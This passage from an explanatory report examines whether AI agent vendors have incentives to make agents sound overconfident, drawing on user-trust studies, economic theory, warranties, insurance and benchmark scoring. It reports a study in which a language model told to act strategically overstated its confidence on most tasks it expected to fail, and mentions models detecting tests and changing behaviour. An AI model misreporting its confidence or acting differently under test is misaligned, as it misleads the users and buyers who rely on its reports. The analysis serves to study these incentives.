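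They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were especially likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. So an agent can ask questions and still please its users, but asking can also make it look more reliable than it is. The researchers had chosen questions that would matter to the recommendation, and users may be less patient with an agent that asks needless ones.

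Interview participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) consistently said they wanted to know how sure an AI is. In the accompanying experiment, people generally rated answers marked high-confidence better than those marked low-confidence, although the effects were small. These findings are compatible, since someone can want to see a confidence label and still be happier with an answer when its marked confidence is high.

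### Whether doubt changes what people rely on

The wording of an AI's answer affects how much people rely on it much more than how much they like it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an AI's answer to a trivia question 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm completely sure it's". Even with the fairly neutral "I would answer it's", they relied on the answer 68% of the time.

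People need such cues because they are poor at judging an answer from its explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran experiments with 301 people, using answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants read each answer with the model's explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. For a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, their estimate was higher for the correct one about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75–78% of the time, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that was missing from the explanations.

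Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell which were correct. In one set of multiple-choice questions, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A vendor could therefore make its agent seem more reliable by having it write longer reports, without the agent stating anything false or claiming to be certain.

Steyvers and colleagues also varied whether the model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. In those cases, participants estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, probably because most of them didn't know enough to do better when the model was unsure. A buyer gains more from an honest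 warning that the agent is unsure if someone competent can take over the task.

A neutral tone can be more persuasive than a very assertive one. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people how strongly they believed various statements, before and after reading an AI response. Beliefs changed most after detailed responses in a neutral tone, with neither hedges nor words such as "undoubtedly". Assertive responses also moved beliefs towards the AI's position but made fewer people change sides. The model left out words such as "might" by default, so it needed no special instructions to produce the neutral tone. An agent that lists what it did in detail, without mentioning doubt, may be more convincing than one that insists it is right.

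Confidence matters less in some settings. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, found that confidence didn't strongly predict when people switched their decisions. The quality of the AI's explanations substantially influenced the AI's effect.

### Well-placed and badly placed doubt

Most of these experiments used a system that answers questions, but Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied one that takes actions. An AI worker using GPT-4.1 followed instructions for placing puzzle pieces from a person who couldn't see its board. It chose the right piece only 36% of the time. The researchers showed recordings to 210 people in the UK and asked whether they would accept each move.

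With the worker's original messages, people accepted 79% of the right moves and 78% of the wrong ones, so the messages didn't help them tell the two apart. The researchers then added a precise description of the piece the worker had placed. In two other versions, they also hedged some of the descriptions. In the first, they used their knowledge of the correct piece to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the second, they hedged wherever the model's own estimates showed high uncertainty.

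| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

Suppose the worker makes 100 moves, 36 of them right. With descriptions alone, people would accept about 28 right moves and 37 wrong ones. If hedges were added only to wrong moves, people would accept 23 wrong moves and about two fewer right ones than with descriptions alone. If hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty, they would accept about four fewer wrong moves and seven fewer right ones, although these differences from descriptions alone weren't statistically significant. Participants were judging recordings, so they said what they would do but didn't experience the consequences.

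Some researchers have found that expressing doubt when it is warranted also raises trust. Kim and colleagues describe earlier work on a music recommendation chatbot, in which accurate confidence signals increased trust the most without leading people to rely on it too much. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and others in which appropriately expressed uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than either too little or too much confidence. People in Kim and colleagues' own experiment may therefore have wanted to use the system less partly because its hedges carried no information.

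If so, a vendor's incentive depends on how well calibrated its agent is. If the agent can predict when it is likely to fail, the vendor can have it express doubt in those cases and may gain trust. If the agent is poorly calibrated, expressing doubt makes users distrust good work and flags few errors, so the vendor has more to gain by leaving it out. Vendors of poorly calibrated agents may therefore have the least reason to warn buyers, even though those buyers most need a warning.

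### When people find out about the errors

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of taking confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone described it in 2004 in research on how people judge advisers. In 2007 Tenney and colleagues found a limit to it in a study of testimony, where confident witnesses lost credibility once their errors were exposed.

The two findings are compatible. A listener who can't check a statement has to judge it mostly by how it sounds. If the listener later learns that the statement was false, a speaker who sounded sure is more clearly wrong than one who said "probably", because the confident speaker made a stronger claim.

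Most of the AI experiments belong to the first situation. Nahar and colleagues didn't tell participants which answers were false during the rating task. Neither did Kim and colleagues, although their participants could look for the answer themselves. These designs favour the system that sounds sure. Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. *When Should I Trust This?* also warns that unreliable confidence indicators undermine trust.

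Users may also misunderstand an accurate confidence score. Some participants in *When Should I Trust This?* took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance of being correct, but a user could also read it as a sign that someone has already verified the answer. That user will check too little, even if the agent is perfectly calibrated.

### Choosing between good and bad systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, came closer to observing a purchase. They created what economists call a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones (the lemons). Their 330 participants made 30 decisions each, ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on loan applications and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons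 15%. After each decision, participants learned whether it was correct. A correct decision earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names (no disclosure). Others also saw an accuracy score (partial disclosure), which helped but could mislead, because one lemon in three had a high score despite performing badly in use. A third group saw the score and a rating of the data behind each system (full disclosure), and could use the two together to identify the good systems with certainty.

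The researchers expected people to get about 55% of the decisions right on their own. It therefore made sense to delegate only if the chosen system was likely to do better than that. The experiment's settings imply these chances:

| Lemons among the ten systems | System chosen at random is right | System chosen from those with high scores is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
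| 9 | 23% | 34% |

With six lemons, for example, the six high-scoring systems are the four good ones and two lemons. One chosen at random has a (4/6 × 90%) + (2/6 × 15%), or 65%, chance of being right. The accuracy score alone is enough to make delegation worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. With nine lemons, three of the four high-scoring systems are lemons, so people should delegate only under full disclosure.

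Showing accuracy scores didn't significantly change how often participants delegated, but it led them to pick lemons less often. With three lemons in the pool, participants who saw the scores earned 36 more coins per ten decisions than those who saw only names, equivalent to a little over one extra correct answer. With six lemons they earned 24 more coins, and with nine there was no significant gain.

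People adjusted too little to the number of lemons in the market. Across the groups with no disclosure and partial disclosure, they delegated 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% when there were six and 33% when there were nine. So they used AI too rarely when most of the systems were good, and too often when nearly all were bad and would probably do worse than they would. They learned little about how common the lemons were from 30 rounds of feedback.

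People given full disclosure still delegated too little. They almost always avoided the lemons and could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30. Only 30 people received full disclosure, all with nine lemons in the pool. Seeing so many bad systems may have made them wary of the good one, and they might have delegated more if there had been fewer lemons.

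Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants had too much faith in their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. The experiment didn't test these explanations against each other. Across all groups, people who were more familiar with a task delegated less, which fits the first explanation. The researchers also mention risk aversion, but participants' stated willingness to take risks didn't predict how often they delegated. With so little money at stake, some people may have preferred to do the task themselves.

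These results suggest that trustworthy information about quality can help a vendor with a good agent win customers from worse products, but it may not persuade people who prefer to do the work themselves. Partial disclosure can also benefit a vendor whose bad agent scores well on tests, because buyers can't distinguish that agent from a good one.

The experiment doesn't show whether a confident manner wins sales, because none of the systems spoke and the researchers' rules determined all the displayed scores. Participants also didn't pay a vendor, and gave up only the chance to answer for themselves when they delegated. The researchers replaced the pool of systems after every decision, so nobody could stay with a good system or drop a bad one, as a customer can when deciding whether to renew.

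### Consumers and firms

Xing makes an exception for agents that handle supply chains, financial trading or medical diagnosis. Errors in these areas are so damaging that Xing expects buyers to pay for an agent that can detect its own uncertainty. The exception matters because these agents are often sold to firms, while the experiments mostly recruited individuals through online platforms and none studied companies choosing a supplier.

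High stakes may not be enough to make people careful. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants almost stopped saying "I don't know" once they could consult an AI, even when errors cost them money. With AI advice, they also reported much more confidence in their answers. If employees respond the same way, a firm with a lot to lose from an overconfident agent could still fail to notice the problem.

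A firm's stronger advantage is the number of tasks it can track. Suppose an agent estimates its chance of success at 80% but succeeds only 60% of the time. A consumer who gives it ten tasks would expect two failures based on that estimate, but would see four on average. Even if the estimate were right, four or more failures would happen about 12% of the time, so the consumer could easily attribute them to bad luck. A firm that gives the agent 1,000 similar tasks would see about 400 failures instead of 200, far too many to be chance. A firm also usually keeps the same agent for months, unlike the participants in the lemons experiment, so what it learns about the agent remains useful.

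A firm with thousands of cases on file can judge an agent's reliability better than a consumer can, but only if someone records the failures. The firm can often see whether a payment went through or a program passed its tests. But customers may not report a customer-service agent's wrong answers, and the firm may then count those cases as resolved. Unless it checks a sample of cases itself, it can see the agent's errors no better than a consumer can.

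## Would reputation stop a vendor from exaggerating?

A firm that records its agent's failures can cancel the contract and warn other buyers. A vendor that expects this has a reason to keep its agent's claims modest, because exaggeration may bring in a few fees now but lose the customer later. Economists have studied this kind of trade-off since the early 1980s and found that fear of losing customers restrains a seller only under certain conditions.

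### Cheap talk and proof

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing to make and that the listener can't check. The standard account is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). If buyers believed a vendor who said its agent gets 95% of tasks right, a vendor whose agent got 60% right would say the same, so buyers would learn nothing from the claim. A company can more safely believe its own engineers, who also suffer if it relies too much on the agent they built. Crawford and Sobel showed that people between these extremes can still communicate, but more vaguely as their interests diverge. A speaker with a mild bias might credibly sort tasks into "probably fine" and "doubtful" but be unable to convey an exact probability.

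The outcome changes if the seller can prove what it says. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that sellers of good products should then disclose their quality voluntarily. Imagine four vendors whose agents are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. If all four stay silent, buyers expect the average, 75%, so the vendor at 90% gains by proving its figure. The other three now average 70%, so the vendor at 80% gains by proving its own. The vendor at 70% follows for the same reason, and buyers can work out that the only silent vendor has the worst agent.

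A vendor can prove an agent's average success rate with enough test results. The agent's claims about a single task are much closer to cheap talk, because the user can't look inside the agent to check whether "I'm confident this works" reflects its real estimate. The user can only delegate the task and see what happens. But if the user deals with the agent repeatedly, its past statements could count against it.

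### The Confidence Game

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model a user who deals with the same agent twice. In each round the user has a task, which they can do themselves at a cost of e in effort, and which then always succeeds. Or they can pay the agent a smaller fee, c, and risk a failure. A completed task is worth r. The user should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above:

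**1 − (e − c) / r**

This is the earlier escalation rule written in different symbols. With the paper's values (r = 1, e = 0.50, c = 0.10), the threshold is 60%.

The agent privately learns whether the task is easy (an 85% chance of success) or hard (a 15% chance of success). It then reports either high or low confidence. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic agent reports whatever will earn it the most fees over the two rounds. The agent earns its fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. Agents also differ in ability. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, while a less able one finds only 20% easy.

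The user doesn't know which kind of agent they have. They start with a belief about its honesty and ability and revise it after each report and each outcome, but they see an outcome only if they delegated the task. In a real market the vendor collects the fee, so the "agent" in this model is best read as the vendor and its software together. The agent knows its chances of success exactly, so any false report comes from the incentive rather than poor self-knowledge.

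### Why honest reporting breaks down

If the user believes that every agent reports honestly, they take a high-confidence report to mean that the task is easy. Easy tasks still fail 15% of the time, so the user blames any failure on bad luck. An agent with a hard task can therefore report high confidence, collect the fee, fail, and keep the user's trust. If it reports low confidence instead, it earns nothing and reveals that it found the task hard, which makes it look less able.

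Let δ be the weight the agent puts on this round's fee, and 1 − δ the weight on the next. Let V(low) and V(high) be the weighted value of its future business after each report. An agent with a hard task will tell the truth only if:

**V(low) − V(high) ≥ δc**

The left side is the future business that the agent gains by being honest, and the right side is the fee it gives up. Since a low report makes the agent look less able, it can't bring in more future business than a high one, so the left side is zero or negative. The right side is always positive. In the final round there is no future business, and the agent simply loses the fee by being honest. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium: if users expected it, strategic agents would do better by lying. (For the first round, the proof sets aside cases in which both sides could do better in the second.)

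### When a strategic agent holds back

The user will tolerate some bluffing if enough high reports are true. Suppose half of all agents are honest and half are able, so that half of the tasks are easy, and strategic agents always report high confidence. Out of 100 tasks, honest agents report high on 25 easy ones and low on 25 hard ones, while strategic agents report high on 25 easy ones and 25 hard ones. The user therefore sees 75 high reports, 50 of them on easy tasks. About 62% of those 75 tasks would succeed, which is just above the 60% threshold, so the user keeps delegating. If only 40% of the agents were honest, the success rate would be 59% and the user would stop.

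A failure is costly for the agent in this example. It lowers the user's belief that the agent is honest from 50% to 13%, and the user won't delegate in the next round. An agent that bluffs on a hard task gains a fee now but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. If ρ is the chance of success on a hard task, the agent always bluffs when:

**δ > (1 − δ) × (1 − ρ)**

The agent bluffs on every hard task if the current fee matters to it more than 85% as much as the next one. A more patient agent holds back on some hard tasks, but in this example it still bluffs on about 65% of them. It can't stop altogether, because users would then go back to treating failures as bad luck, and bluffing would again carry no penalty.

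A better reputation can make an agent more likely to exaggerate. Suppose the user starts out 90% sure that the agent is honest. After one failure, the user is still 57% sure and delegates again. A strategic agent in this position bluffs on every hard task, however much it cares about the future, because a single failure won't lose it the user.

In the model, an agent may also understate its confidence, because it can't visibly fail at a task the user keeps. But this happens in equilibrium only if the user thinks the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest.

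### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. They told it the rules, the user's beliefs about it and its true chance of success, and asked which report it would send in the first round. They did this 4,000 times, over 25 combinations of beliefs and four values of δ. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and understated its confidence on fewer than 2% of the easy ones.

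It bluffed less than the theory predicts. When a strategic agent should always bluff because today's fee matters most, it bluffed on 72% of hard tasks. Much of the shortfall is explained by its underestimating how likely the user was to delegate after a high report. In cases where the user was certain to delegate, its stated estimate of that chance averaged 68%.

The prompt described the model as "STRATEGIC", with instructions that such an agent's report need not match the truth and that it should maximise its payoff. The experiment therefore shows that a model can work out that exaggeration raises its payoff and act on it, but not that an ordinary agent would do so without such instructions. Some of the bluffing may have come from the assigned role rather than the fee. The model still bluffed on about 47% of hard tasks in the nine belief settings where, according to the theory, the user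 trusts the agent too little for its report to matter, compared with 61% in the other settings.

The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. Across the five versions with usable results, the model bluffed on 56% to 86% of hard tasks. It bluffed least with the version used for the main results, which made it work out its payoffs before choosing. Arghal and colleagues point out that a vendor could instead write hidden instructions that make its agent exaggerate more.

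In another test, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to estimate its chances of being right. It answered each question twice, once after a plain request and once as an agent in the game.

| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Signed calibration gap | 0.096 | 0.192 |
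| Average confidence when right, minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Correct answers among those rated 90% or higher | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The calibration gap doubled, but nearly two-thirds of the increase came from a fall in accuracy. Arghal and colleagues couldn't explain the fall, which was similar when they shortened the game prompt, allowed longer answers or removed the instruction to reason about the user. The model's confidence also became much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, which is stronger evidence of distortion. In the game, it reported exactly 100% confidence 56% of the time.

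### What the user loses

To estimate the harm, Arghal and colleagues fed the model's reports to a simulated user. On average, a user who took every report at face value lost 68% of what they would have gained by delegating to agents that were all honest.

A warier user could recover only part of the loss, because 71% of it came from information that the reports no longer contained. If honest agents would have saved a user $100, the trusting user saves $32. A user who knows exactly how strategic agents report, and how common they are, saves about $52. Even that user can't recover the other $48, because once an agent gives hard tasks the same label as easy ones, the user can only delegate all the tasks with that label or none of them.

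Ability matters as well as honesty. If every agent were strategic, the trusting user would be better off without an agent if fewer than 64% of agents were able. Even if all were able, the user would lose 36% of the possible gain.

The 68% figure depends partly on two assumptions. The researchers asked the model only for its first-round report and assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, where two-thirds of the loss occurs. They also assumed that less able agents would make the same reports as an able one. When they tested a less able agent in some of the same situations, its bluffing rate on hard tasks was 11 percentage points lower, so the true loss may be somewhat smaller.

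### Longer relationships and different pay

Arghal and colleagues model two rounds and argue that the second can stand for all the business that follows. This is a reasonable way to represent how much the vendor values future business, since a vendor with a five-year contract has little reason to risk it for one fee. But a longer relationship also gives the user more evidence, which the two-round model leaves out. An able strategic agent that always reports high confidence succeeds on 71% of its tasks, while an honest agent succeeds on 85% of the tasks for which it reports high confidence. A user couldn't tell the two apart from one failure, but a firm with many tasks on record would notice the difference.

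The model's user is also short-sighted and never delegates a task just to learn about the agent. Businesses do this when they run a pilot before signing a contract. Repeat business customers are therefore harder to fool than the user in the model, provided they can see the agent's failures. The user in the model always sees them, but businesses that use agents for customer service don't always see them.

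A longer relationship doesn't always help either. Arghal and colleagues describe a model by Ely and Välimäki (2003) in which customers learn about a mechanic only by hiring one. The mechanic's desire to look good can lead customers to stop hiring the mechanic altogether, even though this leaves both sides worse off.

The theory also allows only two levels of confidence. In the mathematics test, the model could give any number from 0 to 1 and still exaggerated, which suggests that this limit matters less than it might seem. But that test used the same model, and nobody has shown that newer or more carefully trained models would react the same way.

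The most important assumption is that the agent earns the same fee whether it succeeds or fails. This is true of a subscription or a charge per conversation, but not of a fee per resolved case. Suppose the vendor refunds the fee after every failure. In the last round, bluffing on a hard task then earns only 15% of the fee on average, but the strategic agent still bluffs because that is more than nothing. To make bluffing unprofitable with these numbers, the vendor has to return the fee and add at least 18% of it as compensation. A refund alone is enough only if running the agent costs the vendor more than 15% of the fee, because bluffing then loses money on average.

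The calculation assumes that someone notices every failure. The contract penalties worked out earlier had to be much larger because many errors go undetected.

### When calibration is worth paying for

A vendor might also choose honesty because buyers will pay for it. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) asks when accurate warnings about an AI system's weak spots are valuable. "Jagged" means that such a system can do well on one task and fail on another that looks almost the same.

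Gans compares the system to a bridge. The pylons are the things it knows, and the planks between them sag more on longer spans. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres. An average score misleads buyers in the same way, because a user with random tasks will land in the system's large gaps more often than a count of the gaps suggests.

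Suppose the user can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres. A user who can't see the pylons should refuse to cross, because 6.8 metres exceeds that limit, while one who can see them crosses only the short spans. The table applies Gans's payoff formula, in which a perfectly reliable crossing is worth 1, a 6-metre span is worth 0 and a longer span has a negative value. Gans discusses the original bridge and the one with twice as many pylons, and the middle rows extend the same calculation.

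| Number of pylons | Spans | Without warnings: share crossed, value | With accurate warnings: share crossed, value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 m and 8 m | 0%, 0 | 20%, 0.13 |
| 10% more | 1.8 m and 7.3 m | 0%, 0 | 20%, 0.14 |
| 20% more | 1.7 m and 6.7 m | 100%, 0.06 | 20%, 0.14 |
| Twice as many | 1 m and 4 m | 100%, 0.43 | 100%, 0.43 |

Gans finds that calibration and general improvement are complements while the system is too unreliable to use blindly, meaning each makes the other more valuable. Once the system is good enough to use blindly, they become substitutes, and calibration loses value as the system improves.

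Gans looks at this from the user's side, but the table also shows what happens to a vendor that charges per task. On the original bridge, a buyer who would have refused the product uses it for 20% of their tasks if given accurate warnings, so the vendor earns fees by being honest. With 20% more pylons, the buyer would have used the product for every task, and the same warnings reduce that to 20%. The buyer is better off, but the vendor loses four-fifths of its fees unless it can raise the price. A vendor's incentive to be honest may therefore be weakest just after its agent becomes good enough for people to rely on without checking.

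The point at which this happens depends on the stakes. A buyer who drafts internal memos can tolerate long spans, while one who approves loans can't, so the same agent may be safe to use without checking for memos but not for loans. This supports Xing's view that buyers will pay for calibration in high-stakes work. Buyers can also learn an agent's weak spots through experience, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks vary in many ways.

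### Guarantees from vendors

A warranty can make a claim about quality believable because it costs more to offer on a bad product than on a good one, as Grossman argued in 1981. Suppose a vendor promises $20 for each failure. The promise costs $2 per task if the agent is right 90% of the time and $8 if it is right 60% of the time. If buyers will pay $4 more per task for the promise, only the vendor with the better agent profits from making it.

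Some vendors do offer guarantees, though they don't work quite like this. Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) lets new customers ask for their money back within 90 days if they have used the Fin agent for at least 250 paid conversations. They don't have to prove that anything went wrong, so the guarantee also covers failures that would be hard to document. But the refund covers only what they spent on Fin, up to $1 million, and not the cost of the agent's mistakes. Intercom told Stripe that charging by outcome means it carries "a lot of the risk", since it earns less if Fin does badly. But as in the last round of the game, a vendor that risks only its fee may still gain by taking on tasks its agent will probably fail.

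Fin also promises high-volume customers in a special programme $1 million if their resolution rate doesn't reach 65%. That is far more than a refund and gives the vendor a strong reason not to oversell. But the promise covers the resolution rate, not accuracy, and Fin normally counts a customer's silence after an answer as a resolution. If the guarantee uses the same definition, it could strengthen the incentive to close doubtful cases. For a customer with 100,000 conversations and a rate of 64.9%, another 100 resolutions would save the vendor $1 million, or $10,000 each, compared with its usual fee of $0.99. Most customers are probably far from that threshold, since Fin's average rate is 76%.

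Richpanel, another customer-service vendor, offers a smaller version in its *50% Resolution Guarantee*. New customers can reclaim their first 30 days of subscription fees if its agents resolve less than half of eligible conversations. This guarantee also covers the resolution rate, not the correctness of the answers.

### Insurance

An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a direct interest in knowing how often the agent makes them. In May 2025, Insurance Journal's *Chaucer Launches Standalone TPL Cover for AI Underperformance* reported on a liability policy from the insurer Chaucer and Armilla, a company that specialises in AI risk. The policy covers claims arising from false outputs, performance that worsens over time and other departures from expected behaviour. The two companies had earlier offered a product that worked more like a warranty. Lloyd's, the London insurance market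 where Armilla developed its products, says they protect both vendors and the businesses that use AI.

Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* gives the example of Air Canada, which a tribunal ordered to honour a discount that its chatbot had made up. The policy would have covered the loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. To apply that condition, the insurer needs a figure for expected performance. If the vendor exaggerates it, the insurer pays more claims, so the insurer has good reason to run its own tests of the agent. A buyer with only general insurance may have little protection. One broker said a $5 million policy might cover only $25,000 of AI losses.

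Another company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), combines insurance with certification. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC would set a standard, have independent auditors try to make agents fail, and offer insurance priced according to how safe the agent is. The voice-software company ElevenLabs announced the first such policy for voice agents, after its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) dates the launch to February 2026. ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed that its agents are robust, but its announcement doesn't give a failure rate, so a buyer can't check an agent's claims against the results.

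Insurance can also weaken a vendor's caution, because someone else now pays for the failures. Its effect on the vendor's honesty depends on whether the premium follows the agent's real failure rate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting premiums this way, with regular tests to estimate how often an agent fails and how much damage it could do. It advises against relying on questionnaires, which customers often answer incorrectly, sometimes on purpose. Trout works for AIUC and so has a commercial interest in certification, although the co-authors include people from insurers, universities and AI companies.

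Trout and colleagues describe an AI insurance market that is still small. Policies written for AI cover up to $50 million, a tenth or a hundredth of what the largest users will need. Other insurers are withdrawing. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add a standard clause that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. For most agents, then, no insurer yet closely checks the vendor's claims.

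Even a specialised policy may not cover losses from overconfidence that comes from the underlying model. Three companies supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, so a single defect could lead thousands of customers to make claims at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the supplier's model, including hallucinations. If an agent sounds too sure because of how OpenAI or Anthropic trained its model, the exclusion could apply, and the premium would give nobody a reason to fix it. Trout and colleagues concede that without good technical logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the vendor's own setup caused a loss.

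*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a more targeted arrangement, in which providers register specific promises about what their agents won't do. A provider might promise, for example, that its agent will never issue a refund above a set amount. The arrangement suits rules that an agent either keeps or breaks. Overconfidence is harder to cover, because an agent that estimates an 85% chance of success and then fails hasn't broken a rule, and it takes many tasks to show that its estimates are too high.

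### Certification and published error rates

Buyers who can't test an agent themselves could rely on someone who has. Trout and colleagues compare four current standards and frameworks for AI, including ISO 42001 and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework. Three require or recommend reliability tests but set no pass mark, so a vendor can comply with an unreliable agent. The fourth, AIUC's own standard, requires agents to reach set scores in tests every quarter. Even so, an agent could pass a test of how often it is wrong and still sound equally sure of its right and wrong answers.

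In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) also argue for independent certification, writing for an organisation that promotes it. They want certifiers to look at results in actual use, partly because advanced models increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour. They say voluntary disclosure fails because a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives useful material to regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it, while a competitor that says little avoids these risks. They add that buyers put limited trust in unverified figures.

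This helps explain why vendors haven't all published their error rates, as Grossman and Milgrom's theory predicts they would. Anthropic reported how many dangerous actions its Claude Code filter missed, but Cursor gave no such figure. A buyer who applied the theory strictly would assume that Cursor's filter was worse, but Cursor could also have stayed silent because it saw only disadvantages in publishing, or because the two companies' tests wouldn't have been comparable.

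Moderate commercial harm from publishing is enough to stop the process. In the example with four vendors, suppose publishing a success rate harms a vendor as much as a drop of 12 percentage points in the rate buyers expect from it. The vendor at 90% still publishes, because it gains 15 points over the average of 75%. The vendor at 80% would gain only ten points over the average of those still silent, so it doesn't publish. Buyers then expect 70% from all three silent vendors, and the worst of them looks ten points more reliable than it is, even though it has made no claim.

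## How can overconfidence arise without anyone choosing it?

A vendor can sell an overconfident agent even if nobody at the company wants to mislead buyers. In pretraining, the agent's underlying language model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model's behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. If a guess scores higher than an honest "I don't know", the model learns to guess.

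Much of the overconfidence seems to enter in the second stage. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI paper that Xing was answering, reproduces charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Pretraining does cause false statements. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. But a model that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if it gives its doubtful answers a low probability.

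### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. On such an exam, guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Even a student who guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

Companies use test scores to choose between versions of a model, and then to advertise the version they chose. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row below shows the same results with three points deducted for each wrong answer.

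| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer given | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions, three-point penalty | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than the other model, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A manager who picked the model with the higher accuracy would pick the one that guesses, without deciding that it should guess.

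The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target in the question and set the penalty to match. If t is the target, a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. A target of 75% gives a penalty of 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores, on average:

**0.60 × 1 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.6**

The model scores higher by abstaining. With a 90% chance of being right, the average score for answering is +0.6, and at exactly 75% it is zero. This is the earlier escalation example in different units. One point is worth the $5 cost of a check, so the −0.6 points equal the $3 the buyer lost when the agent acted on a 60% chance.

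Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, tested how the scoring affects a developer's choices. They added a simple safeguard to four leading models of 2025. The model answered each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Kalai and colleagues report these average scores per question:

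| Model | Accuracy: without safeguard, with it | One-point penalty: without safeguard, with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 |

A developer who scored the four models on accuracy would reject the safeguard for all of them, but would adopt it for all of them if the score also subtracted a point for each error.

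Exam tactics can't be the whole explanation, though. The researchers also told the models how the scoring worked. The models abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose, but when it was three or nine points, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time. A well-calibrated model that guessed only because errors carried no penalty would have stopped once they did, so these models must also have overrated their chances of being right.

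### Whether current tests penalise errors

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025. Nine graded each answer as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests coding agents.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, does penalise errors. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones on 3,000 factual questions, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. When the first version launched, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 54.

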